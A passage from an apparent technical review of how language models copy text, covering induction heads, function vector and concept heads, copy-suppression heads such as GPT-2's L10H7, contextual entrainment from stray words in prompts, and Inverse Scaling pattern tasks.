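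The simple copying rule doesn't explain how the model solved the Foo and Bar task. Each label comes after a colon, and half the earlier colons precede "Foo" and half "Bar", so matching on the colon alone would raise both labels equally. The heads must have matched on more than the current token. Crosbie and Shutova tested this by leaving the heads in place but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% did more harm than removing the heads, possibly because a head that attends to the wrong place adds misleading information.

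A later experiment suggests that accuracy on such tasks can fall for different reasons. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) used similar tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and scored the two labels separately. Removing three or more induction heads made the model's accuracy on letter patterns collapse, but removing three made it more accurate on random letters. Part of the effect may therefore be a shift toward answering "Bar" rather than a loss of the ability to tell the two apart. Removing more heads also led the model to produce broken output, which Crosbie and Shutova wouldn't have seen because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels.

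### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion because they also looked for function vector heads, the heads that carry an encoding of the task. To find them, they used prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". They replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task and measured

score = p(correct answer, with the replacement) − p(correct answer, without it).

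If the replacement makes "Cairo" more likely, the head must carry something about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provide. The researchers scored the heads on one set of tasks and used a different set to test the effect of removing them. In most of their models, adding the combined output of the top function vector heads to a shuffled prompt recovered most of the accuracy of an intact prompt.

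Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct but related. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. But a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing heads in order of induction score soon removes function vector heads too.

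Yin and Steinhardt first found, as Crosbie and Shutova had, that removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. In the larger models, this difference almost disappeared when they left the top function vector heads in place, but removing function vector heads still hurt performance when they left the top induction heads in place.

Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ from earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure. This is convincing for Olsson and colleagues, who measured the loss difference, but not for Crosbie and Shutova, who, like Yin and Steinhardt, measured accuracy on tasks. Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function vector heads, which could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. They saw large effects after removing only the top 1% of induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt's figures suggest that few of those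 are also function vector heads.

The difference in tasks probably matters more. Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word-pair tasks use arbitrary labels such as "Foo", which a model can learn only from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt mostly used tasks such as naming a capital or an antonym, where the examples show which task to do and the model answers from what it learned in training. Heads that retrieve tokens from the prompt should matter more for the first kind of task, while function vector heads, which encode the task, should matter more for the second. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with the function vector heads left intact would show how much each explanation contributes.

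Copying may still play a part in how function vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider an alternative, that these heads implement both mechanisms and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

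HAPAX tests the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model too, and removing them lowered its accuracy on abstractive tasks, so they don't need the usual burst of strong induction heads to form. The HAPAX model kept some prefix matching, however, so weaker induction heads may still be a stepping stone. Training also stopped at step 19,900, not long after function vector heads first become prominent in the Pythia models, so a difference could still have emerged later.

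We can correctly predict from the circuit that masking repeated pairs will remove the bump and most of the copying, but we can't predict how the model will do on abstractive tasks. If we assume that a model wants to predict every token well, we wrongly expect HAPAX to continue a repeated random string. We correctly expect it to avoid repetition if we assume instead that it cares only about the tokens that count in its loss. The speaker's goal doesn't help us predict that a model that names capitals better than its normal counterpart will fail to repeat the first of three words.

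## How large models copy a repeated passage

In a two-layer model, one previous-token head and one induction head are enough to continue a repeated random string. Larger models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and many of them can affect the same next-token prediction. Experiments on models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters count against three predictions that follow from the two-head account alone: that a large model will copy a repeated passage from any distance, that it will copy whenever the current token has appeared before, and that it will stop copying once its induction heads are removed.

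### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

A tokenizer may split the word "waxwing" into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A standard induction head would copy these one at a time, whatever word they form. This works for repeating a text but not for translating one, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for heads that copy a word as a unit.

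They wrote a line of random tokens that ended in "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens on a new line and added "w", so that the correct next token was "ax". In a second version they replaced the whole first line with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They ran the model on the second version, but for one head they inserted the output that it had produced in the first. They did this at the position just before the final "w", where the next token is "w" and not "ax". A head that copies one token at a time should therefore help with "w" and do nothing for "ax". If the inserted output makes "ax" more likely anyway, the head has probably carried the whole word. The concept copying score of head h is the average, over many words, of

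p(c₂ | output of h inserted) − p(c₂ | nothing inserted),

where c₂ is the word's second token. Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names and other terms. They also gave each head a token copying score, for which they put random tokens in place of the word and measured the change for the very next token.

The researchers scored every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B on concept copying and token copying. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. To test whether concept heads were only copying several tokens ahead, whatever those tokens were, the researchers measured how much each head promoted the second token of a random run. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

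The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it reads as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window". The concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has read the whole word and can store its meaning. Across the model's heads, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the end of the next word. But the third-strongest token head also attended to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

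### Paraphrase instead of copying

To find out what each kind of head is needed for, the researchers gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list repeated the first, translated it, or gave a synonym or antonym for each word. They then replaced the outputs of the strongest heads of one kind with their averages over other text. In Llama-2-7B the results were:

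| Heads removed | Repeating nonsense tokens | Repeating English words | Translations, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Concept heads | Little change | Little change | Accuracy drops |

A model can still copy English words after either set of heads is removed, because the other route still works. Only the token heads can copy nonsense, because it has no meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing the token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation between the routes was also weaker for single-token words, which token heads may help translate too.

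Llama-2-7B could still paraphrase a sentence after Feucht and colleagues removed its top 32 token-level induction heads, out of 1,024 heads in total. A forecaster who knew only about token-level induction would not expect this, because removing those heads should stop the model from repeating the sentence. The sentence, shown twice to encourage copying, begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The altered model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest, keeping most of the meaning. With as many token-level heads removed, Llama-3-8B turned a short Python loop into a list comprehension, a more compact way to write such a loop.

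The model's name comes from research on reading. Some people with a brain injury can grasp a written word's meaning without access to its sound or spelling, and one such patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot". The comparison fits these outputs, but they are individual examples, and the researchers don't report how often paraphrase occurs. They chose 32 heads because at that number the effect was visible but copying had not stopped altogether.

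Another experiment gives better evidence that the concept heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model now wrote the Chinese word for "child". The swap worked best with about 80 heads. When the researchers swapped the outputs of function vector heads instead, the model still translated the Japanese word, but into Italian. So the concept heads mostly determine which word to translate, and the function vector heads determine the language. The two types of head aren't fully separate, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function vector head.

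### Translation by heads that copy random tokens

Three years earlier, Olsson and colleagues had found single heads that seemed to do both jobs. In their model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, they picked out heads that passed the test on repeated random tokens, then looked at what the same heads did on meaningful text. The copying score in their results measures how much a head raises the probability of the token it attends to:

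| What the head does on meaningful text | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches patterns | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues give both layer numbers for the pattern-matching head.

The researchers gave the model the same passage in English, French and German. At each word, the translation head attended to the earlier word that matched the meaning of the next one, so its attention jumped back and forth where the languages differed in word order. The head often didn't directly raise the logit of the correct translation. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output first.

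The test for the pattern-matching head used lines that each followed one of four templates and ended in a number identifying the template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which also has a month followed by an animal. It attended much less to the line with "grey bird", even though that line also contains the word "bird". On similar texts, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions.

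Olsson and colleagues point out that copying is a special case of translation, from English into English. A head that matches by meaning will also match a token with itself, so it can pass a test that uses identical tokens. The translation head could therefore be a concept head that passed the random-token test, which would fit its early layer and low copying score. But its prefix-matching score was 0.85, while the concept heads in Llama-2-7B put at most about 0.20 of their attention on the next random token, by a slightly different measure. It may instead be one of the mixed heads. Either way, a high score on random tokens isn't enough to tell whether a head will copy tokens or meanings when the text has both.

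### Heads that lower the copied token

Some attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. L10H7 then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

An induction head matches the current token, whereas L10H7 mainly matches the token that the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues tested this by computing a table from the weights, with a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token that might be in the text. In 95.72% of the rows, the largest entry paired the token with itself. The pairing was much weaker when they replaced the predicted token with the current one, so the head doesn't just match repeats of the current token. A second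 table showed that, for 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made that token one of the ten whose logits fell most.

To measure how much of the head's work this description covers, they removed everything from its output except suppression of tokens that the model was predicting. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output completely, using

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed.

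Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered model's probabilities and the original ones, which is zero when the two agree. The share came to 76.9% on text like GPT-2's training data. This is an unusually complete account of one head, but McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly or weakly, which a forecaster would most like to know.

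In one of their examples, a text mentions a "tourist area in Beijing" and later continues "A university in". Because "Beijing" followed the earlier "in", an induction head should promote "Beijing", but the next word in the text is "Northeastern". In an illustration with invented numbers, the model without either kind of head gives "Beijing" a probability of 0.10 and "Northeastern" 0.02. If an induction head adds 2 to the logit of "Beijing", its probability rises to 0.45 and that of "Northeastern" falls to 0.012. If L10H7 then subtracts 1.5, "Beijing" drops to 0.15 and "Northeastern" recovers to 0.019. The induction head works as described, yet "Beijing" is still an unlikely next word. A forecaster who knew only that the induction head was present couldn't tell whether the probability would be 0.45 or 0.15.

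The same suppression needn't stop a model from copying a random string. In the earlier example with *lamp seven crust Ohio*, an induction head raised the logit of "Ohio" by 15, which gave it a probability of about 0.98. Subtracting 1.5 from that logit would still leave the probability at 0.94. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 suppresses the right answer on repeated random tokens more strongly than any other head. Olsson and colleagues had probably found heads of this kind when they noticed that some heads attend to the correct token and lower its logit.

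Suppression may nevertheless help prediction overall. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of L10H7, GPT-2 Small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They don't know whether this is why such heads form. They also found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models. In GPT-2 Medium, they found it in two of the three heads that most opposed the correct answer on one task. They had no detailed account of how it works in Pythia or GPT-2 Medium.

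That task uses sentences that introduce two people, say John and Mary, and then mention Mary again as she gives something to John. The model has to predict the last word, "John". In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy "John" to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head make it less likely, though not by enough to change the top prediction. Heads that consistently favored the wrong name had puzzled earlier researchers. If suppression depends on what the model is predicting and not on what is true, these heads have no special preference for wrong answers. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers the same possibility for heads that seem to favor facts over false statements in the prompt. These heads may suppress copying in general, in which case they would also suppress copying from a true statement.

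Whether suppression matters depends on how far training has gone. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period in training when models do worse than chance at preferring the correct name to a repeated one. When performance is lowest, the models already promote the repeated name, but the heads that suppress it develop later. In the finished models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the main suppressing heads put an average of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 of their attention, respectively, on the second occurrence of the repeated name. A prediction that a model will copy could therefore be right for an early snapshot and wrong for the finished model, even though both contain heads that copy.

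### Removing the strongest head

Copy suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. In the Beijing example, removing the induction head takes away the 2 it added to the logit. But the model then hardly predicts "Beijing", so most of the suppression disappears too. If all of it disappeared, the logit would fall by only 0.5, and the head would look a quarter as strong as it is. McDougall and colleagues saw this happen with John and Mary. When they removed the three heads that copy "John", later heads made up for part of the loss. Weaker suppression by L10H7 and its partner accounted for 39% of this compensation, and other heads began to copy the name.

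This may help explain a result in *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026), a preprint mainly about how models represent words. As a side experiment, Saldaña Ulloa measured how well eight small models completed a repeated artificial sequence. He set the output of the strongest induction head to zero, and separately did the same to the whole feed-forward block in that layer. The more negative the score, the better the copying, so a positive change means damage:

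| Model | Score before | Change without the head | Change without the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | −12.66 | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| GPT-2 Small | −12.57 | −0.06 | +0.12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −12.63 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| OPT-125M | −12.25 | +0.47 | +0.14 |
| OPT-350M | −12.44 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | −11.40 | +1.41 | +2.16 |
| Pythia-160M | −17.68 | +1.65 | +0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | −12.36 | +0.09 | −0.27 |

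Removing the feed-forward block did more damage than removing the head in five models, and less in three. The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward block is much larger than a head, and zeroing it gives every later layer unusual inputs. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads contribute to copying, not that they matter more than the feed-forward blocks.

In five of the eight models, removing the strongest head changed the score by less than 1%. This head stood out clearly from 24 randomly chosen ones only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. All eight models had a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87, so removing a near-perfect induction head can have little effect, probably because other induction heads take over. Doan and colleagues cite a supporting finding by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order, starting with those that copied least, and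 saw total copying capacity fall almost steadily from the start. They take this to mean that nearly all heads contribute some copying, whereas a much smaller group does prefix matching.

These results are consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that removing many token heads at once stops the copying of nonsense text. But the results make it unsafe to predict that removing one head will stop copying, or even that exact copying is the only ability it could damage.

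### When the same country comes up twice

It sounds redundant to say that Mary may go to "France or Spain or Germany or France". It sounds much better if the listener already knows that she will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) used such sentences to test when models repeat a word. They gave people and models the list without its last word, after a text that either set up the two alternatives or only mentioned the three countries and repeated one of them, as in "but especially France".

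People supplied the repeated country 72.3% of the time after the text with alternatives and 28.2% of the time after the other text. Among 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, most of those above 400 million showed the same contrast. The smallest, Pythia-70M, tended to complete the list in the other text with "Germany or Germany".

A head that matches only the current token can't explain the contrast. At the end of "France or Spain or Germany or", the current token is "or", and the earlier instances of "or" are followed by "Spain" and "Germany". Such a head would therefore promote one of these two even after the text without alternatives. If it copied from the most recent match, it would predict "Germany", which Pythia-70M wrote but the larger models mostly did not.

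Boguraev and colleagues then looked at nine of the strongest induction heads in Llama-2-7B, which Feucht and colleagues had identified. These heads attended to the second "France" after the text with alternatives, but didn't attend to the repeated country after the other text.

Token matching could explain this selective attention more simply than sensitivity to whether the repetition makes sense. The text with alternatives contains the phrase "Germany or France", and the list ends in "Germany or". A head that matches the last two tokens would attend to "France" here but would find no such match in the other text. Word order effects support this explanation. When the researchers changed the phrase to "France or Germany", which means the same thing, the heads attended to the repeated country much less, and models were less likely to repeat it. People showed no reliable effect of order, though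 their answers were noisy.

The models store more than the wording. In another experiment, the researchers used a text in which Maria would go to France or Spain for physics, or Germany or France for math. They took the model's internal vector for the "France" linked to one subject and inserted it at a later, ambiguous "France". This made that subject more likely to follow. Each "France" therefore carries information about its context, but the researchers didn't test whether the induction heads use that information. They also measured attention without removing any heads, so the heads' part in the final answer is still uncertain. The experiments do rule out the prediction that larger models will copy whenever the current token has occurred before.

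### A repeat a thousand tokens back

The two-head rule does not depend on distance, so a match a thousand tokens back should work as well as one ten tokens back. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) tested how well ordinary models match this prediction and compared them with models that have a built-in copying component.

Their component, the copy-paste head, works beside the model's usual output layer. It assigns a weight α(j) to every earlier position j and gives each token the sum of the weights at the positions where it occurs. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

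p(v) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(v) + λ Σ_{j: x_j = v} α(j).

λ lies between 0 and 1, and the model computes it anew at each position. When λ is close to 1, the model copies a token from the text, and when λ is close to 0, it predicts in the ordinary way. Training rewards only correct predictions of the next token, with no separate signal for when to copy.

Godey and Artzi trained copy-paste models and ordinary models, all with 1.7 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on random sequences repeated once. On 64-token sequences, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the copy-paste models copied better. The copy-paste models that could attend to the whole text in some or all of their layers predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested.

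So the number of induction heads can be a poor predictor of how well a model copies. But the comparison doesn't show that four heads are enough, because the count leaves out the copy-paste head, which does the same job. Godey and Artzi think this head takes over work that an ordinary model spreads across many heads.

The ordinary models got worse as the sequence grew. When a passage of 1,024 random tokens was repeated once, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million. Guessing uniformly among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats. The whole text was half as long as the 4,096-token sequences used in training, so the repeat was well within the model's range.

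Weak copying alone can't push the loss above that of a uniform guess. The model must have assigned too much probability to other tokens, most likely ones common in web text, which a uniform random draw rarely produces. Its induction heads were too weak at this length to outweigh those predictions. One reason could be that each head divides its attention among more tokens, as in the earlier calculation with made-up match scores. The test can't separate this effect from that of distance, because a longer sequence increases both the number of tokens and the distance.

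Other tests show that copying does not fail at a fixed distance. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in up to 4,096 tokens of filler text and asked for it at the end. The models with full attention, including the ordinary one, found it almost every time. The question repeated the wording around the number, and the filler looked nothing like it. Lv and colleagues' much smaller models also learned to find the right place among about 900 random tokens. Predicting whether a model will copy from a thousand tokens back therefore also requires knowing what else is in the text and how the model was trained.

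Godey and Artzi offer an explanation for why copying is hard for ordinary models to learn. In training, the prediction error starts as a signal with one number per vocabulary token, and the output layer compresses it into a much smaller vector as it passes back through the model. In their model with 135 million parameters, this compression removed more than 99% of the signal's size, while the copy-paste head preserved up to 85% near the start of a text. They also trained models on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model was right only 34% of the time, but the copy-paste model solved the task.

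Two further results support the explanation. Blocking the training signal from passing back through the copy-paste head removed most of the benefit, and the head didn't help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid the squeeze. These results are good evidence about why copying is hard to learn, but they don't explain why it fades as the sequence gets longer.

From the circuit, we can correctly predict that removing the token heads will stop a model from copying nonsense, but not that the model will then paraphrase an ordinary sentence. If we assume the model's goal is to predict text, we correctly expect it to hold back from repeating "Beijing" and to repeat "France" where the text makes that likely, but we wouldn't expect it to do worse than a blind guess on a string that plainly repeats. If we assume it has a speaker's goal instead, we would treat a paraphrase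 as a misunderstood instruction, and we would have no reason to expect one after removing 32 particular heads.

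## Copying that the task does not call for

When a passage repeats, copying usually gives the right next word. On other prompts, it makes the model less likely to give the answer the prompt asks for. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to name "Promotion" as the color of a mango if that word comes before the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more probable, even if it is unrelated to the question.

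### One stray word before a question

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a public collection of simple facts. They used 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colors, and put a short context before each question. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the correct answer was "orange", and the contexts looked like this:

| Type of context | Example | Token whose probability they measured |
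|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, one of which Meta had trained to follow instructions. The context raised the probability of the measured token in all five. With irrelevant and random contexts, the average probability rose by a factor of 10 to 100. With related contexts it rose by a factor of only about 4 to 7, but those tokens started with higher probabilities, roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, probably because "white" is at least a color.

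Even after such a rise, a model seldom writes the word. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the random word rose from 0.034% to 0.35%, while the probability of the correct answer fell only from 38% to 34%. When a question about one country's capital followed a fact about another's, the wrong capital rose from an average rank of 1,757 among all possible next tokens to 38. The correct capital still ranked first, with a logit 7.7 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 over the wrong one.

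Average probabilities can also understate the effect. Across the questions about the inside of fruit, the logit of the random word rose by 3.8, which by itself would multiply the word's odds by about 45. But its average probability rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%, probably because the average depends mostly on a few questions where the word was already unusually likely.

The extra text sometimes helps. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia came first, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish" and similar words. Across all the relations, a related context raised the probability of the correct answer from 39% to 47%, though it also raised the probability of the wrong answer.

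False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" as the location of Greece by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment occurs regardless of what the text means, but that the meaning affects how strong it is.

### What an induction head would do with the mango question

The mango question ends with the token "are", which appeared once before, in "What color are mangoes", so an induction head should promote "mangoes". The rule does not predict a boost for "Promotion", because none of the tokens before "Promotion" appears again. Niu and colleagues therefore distinguish entrainment from the copying that Olsson and colleagues described.

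Only the random word shows this distinction clearly. In the related prompt, "are" also comes before "white", so the circuit predicts a rise for "white" too. An irrelevant sentence can also share a word with the question. For example, if the question ends in "is", an induction head can copy "Ottawa" from "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

Heads that copy without needing a match could explain the result for the random word. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, most heads raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. An induction head might do the same if it found no match and spread its attention over the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a head raises a token's logit by 15 when it gives that token all its attention. If it divides its attention evenly among 12 tokens, each gains 1.25, so a few such heads could produce the average rise of 4.0 in Llama-3.1-8B.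 This mechanism is a guess. Copy suppression would do little to offset the rise, because the heads McDougall and colleagues describe act mainly on tokens the model is already about to predict.

### Switching off the entrainment heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. In outline, the training minimized

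ℓ(distracting token) − ℓ(correct token) + λ × (share of heads switched off),

where ℓ is a token's logit and λ determines how much each switched-off head counts against a solution. Depending on the relation, the search switched off between 30 and 110 heads, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the total.

For capital cities, it switched off 36 heads. Without these heads, the wrong capital had an average rank of 1,290 after a related fact, compared with 38 in the intact model. Switching them off had little effect on other abilities. Accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points on small tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

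However, the search rewards any widening of the gap between the right and wrong answers, so it can also select heads that have little to do with copying. On questions about the inside of fruit, the correct answer led by 2.4 logits with no context and by 1.0 after a related sentence. With the sentence still there but the selected heads off, it led by 11.2, far more than with no context. In another example, the prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for Nigeria's. The second most likely answer was "Berlin", which wasn't in the prompt, and "Moscow" came fourth. Switching off the heads moved "Berlin" to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th, so at least some of these heads probably promote associated words as well as words from the prompt.

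Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. Their own repeat searches weaken this conclusion. Five more searches on the capital-city relation selected between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two of these sets shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that appeared in either. Random selection would have given an overlap of 3% to 5%, so the searches do not pick heads arbitrarily. But since two searches on the same relation can differ this much, different sets for different relations don't necessarily mean different mechanisms.

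In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this directly on 19 relations in the same model. Their prompts put a true fact before a question of the same form, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched for heads once for each relation and once on a mixture of relations, and took the top 80 from each search. On average, 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appeared in the set for a single relation, compared with about six expected by chance.

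Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together contain about 63 of them. The effect of switching heads off is stronger evidence. Switching off the shared heads worked about as well as switching off the heads found for the relation being tested, and both more than restored the lead that the correct answer had lost. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These results fit a largely shared group of heads better than a separate circuit for each relation, although heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation.

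It is unclear how many of these heads are induction heads. Niu and colleagues don't report their heads' prefix-matching scores. In Zheng and Shi's example, "is" comes just before "Tokyo" and again just before the answer, so an ordinary induction head would promote "Tokyo". Their search could therefore well have selected some induction heads.

### From a word to a whole sentence

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. One of their prompts is "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" They computed how much the first sentence raises the model's probability of answering with that same sentence. The score is the average gain per token,

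E = (1/n) Σ_i [ln p(c_i | c, q, c_1 … c_{i−1}) − ln p(c_i | q, c_1 … c_{i−1})],

where c is the context sentence, c_i is the ith of its n tokens and q is the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score averaged 2.11 over 16 relations, so the context made a typical token of the sentence about eight times as likely. Liu and Chu found the same pattern with opinions on topics from the World Values Survey, such as immigration and family life.

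Most of this follows from the induction circuit, unlike the rise of "Promotion". Each token is scored as if the model had already written the tokens before it. Once "Paris" is in the context, it matches the earlier "Paris", so an induction head promotes "is", then "part", and so on to the end. Only the first token's score shows whether a word's score rises without a matching prefix, and the average combines it with the scores of all the other tokens.

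Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the correct answer appeared. The false statements in this test were about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". These are the accuracies in percent:

| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 79.2 | 57.0 | 80.8 |
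| True statement about another subject | 44.7 | 73.0 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| False statement about the same subject | 22.4 | 55.3 | 29.3 | 69.0 |

These losses seem to conflict with Niu and colleagues' finding that the correct capital stayed in first place. One likely reason is that Niu and colleagues' prompts stop in the middle of a sentence that needs only the answer, whereas the prompts here end with a question, after which a model without instruction training may write almost anything. A wrong answer also isn't necessarily a copied one. And a false statement about Tokyo could mislead even a person who had no tendency to copy but trusted it.

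The search for heads again found a shared group. The heads that at least half of Liu and Chu's 16 searches switched off made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Switching off this group lowered the average score in six models from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Accuracy without any context fell by 2.3 percentage points.

### Bigger models and stray words

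How entrainment changes with model size depends on what the context contains. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the rise in a single token's logit in seven Cerebras-GPT models and six Pythia models. They fitted

E(N) = a × N^b,

where E is the rise, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each type of context. A negative b means that the effect shrinks as models grow. For Cerebras-GPT they found:

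| Context | b | Rise at 111 million parameters | Rise at 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the same subject | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related true statement | −0.14 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant true statement | +0.09 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Each doubling in size therefore reduces the effect of a false statement by about 20% and increases that of a random word by about 16%. The Pythia models gave exponents with the same signs. Niu and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 show the same pattern, although they cover only two sizes. Between the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the rise grew from 1.9 to 3.9 for random words and shrank from 4.1 to 3.6 for related statements.

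Putting a random word in the prompt raises that word's logit twice as much in the largest models as in the smallest, but the largest Cerebras-GPT model is less likely than the smallest to write the random word in place of the correct answer. With the random word in the prompt, the correct answer led by 5.5 logits in the smallest model and by 8.2 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues' description of the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens is therefore misleading.

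Liu and Chu compared 20 models from four newer families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Like Kukreja and colleagues, they found that the effect of related true statements shrinks as models get larger. The decline can be modest. For opinion statements, the score in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, where the context still made a typical token of the sentence 28 times as likely.

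The two studies disagree about false statements on the subject of the question. As model size increased, the effect fell to a quarter of its original size in Cerebras-GPT, but Liu and Chu saw a slight increase. This may be because Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word is false, so the average mostly reflects ordinary copying of the other words. Kukreja and colleagues measured only the false word, which a larger model may be less likely to copy because it has learned the correct answer more firmly. Liu and Chu's comparison has no equivalent of a single random word, so the evidence that a random word's effect grows with model size comes mainly from the older models.

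### Instructions to break a pattern or keep a mistake

These experiments gave the models no instruction to ignore the extra text. Two tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, contain explicit instructions that conflict with a likely continuation. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. The organizers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others, and paid people to check a sample of answers from each winning task.

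Tomasz Korbak submitted a task called Pattern Match Suppression. One prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", then gives the first five, "A, B, A, B, A,". The models had to choose between "A" and "B", and the correct choice is "A". The people who checked the answer key agreed with all of it, but every model did badly. In every series except GPT-3, the smallest model got some answers right. Among the larger models, only two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated outputs got any right.

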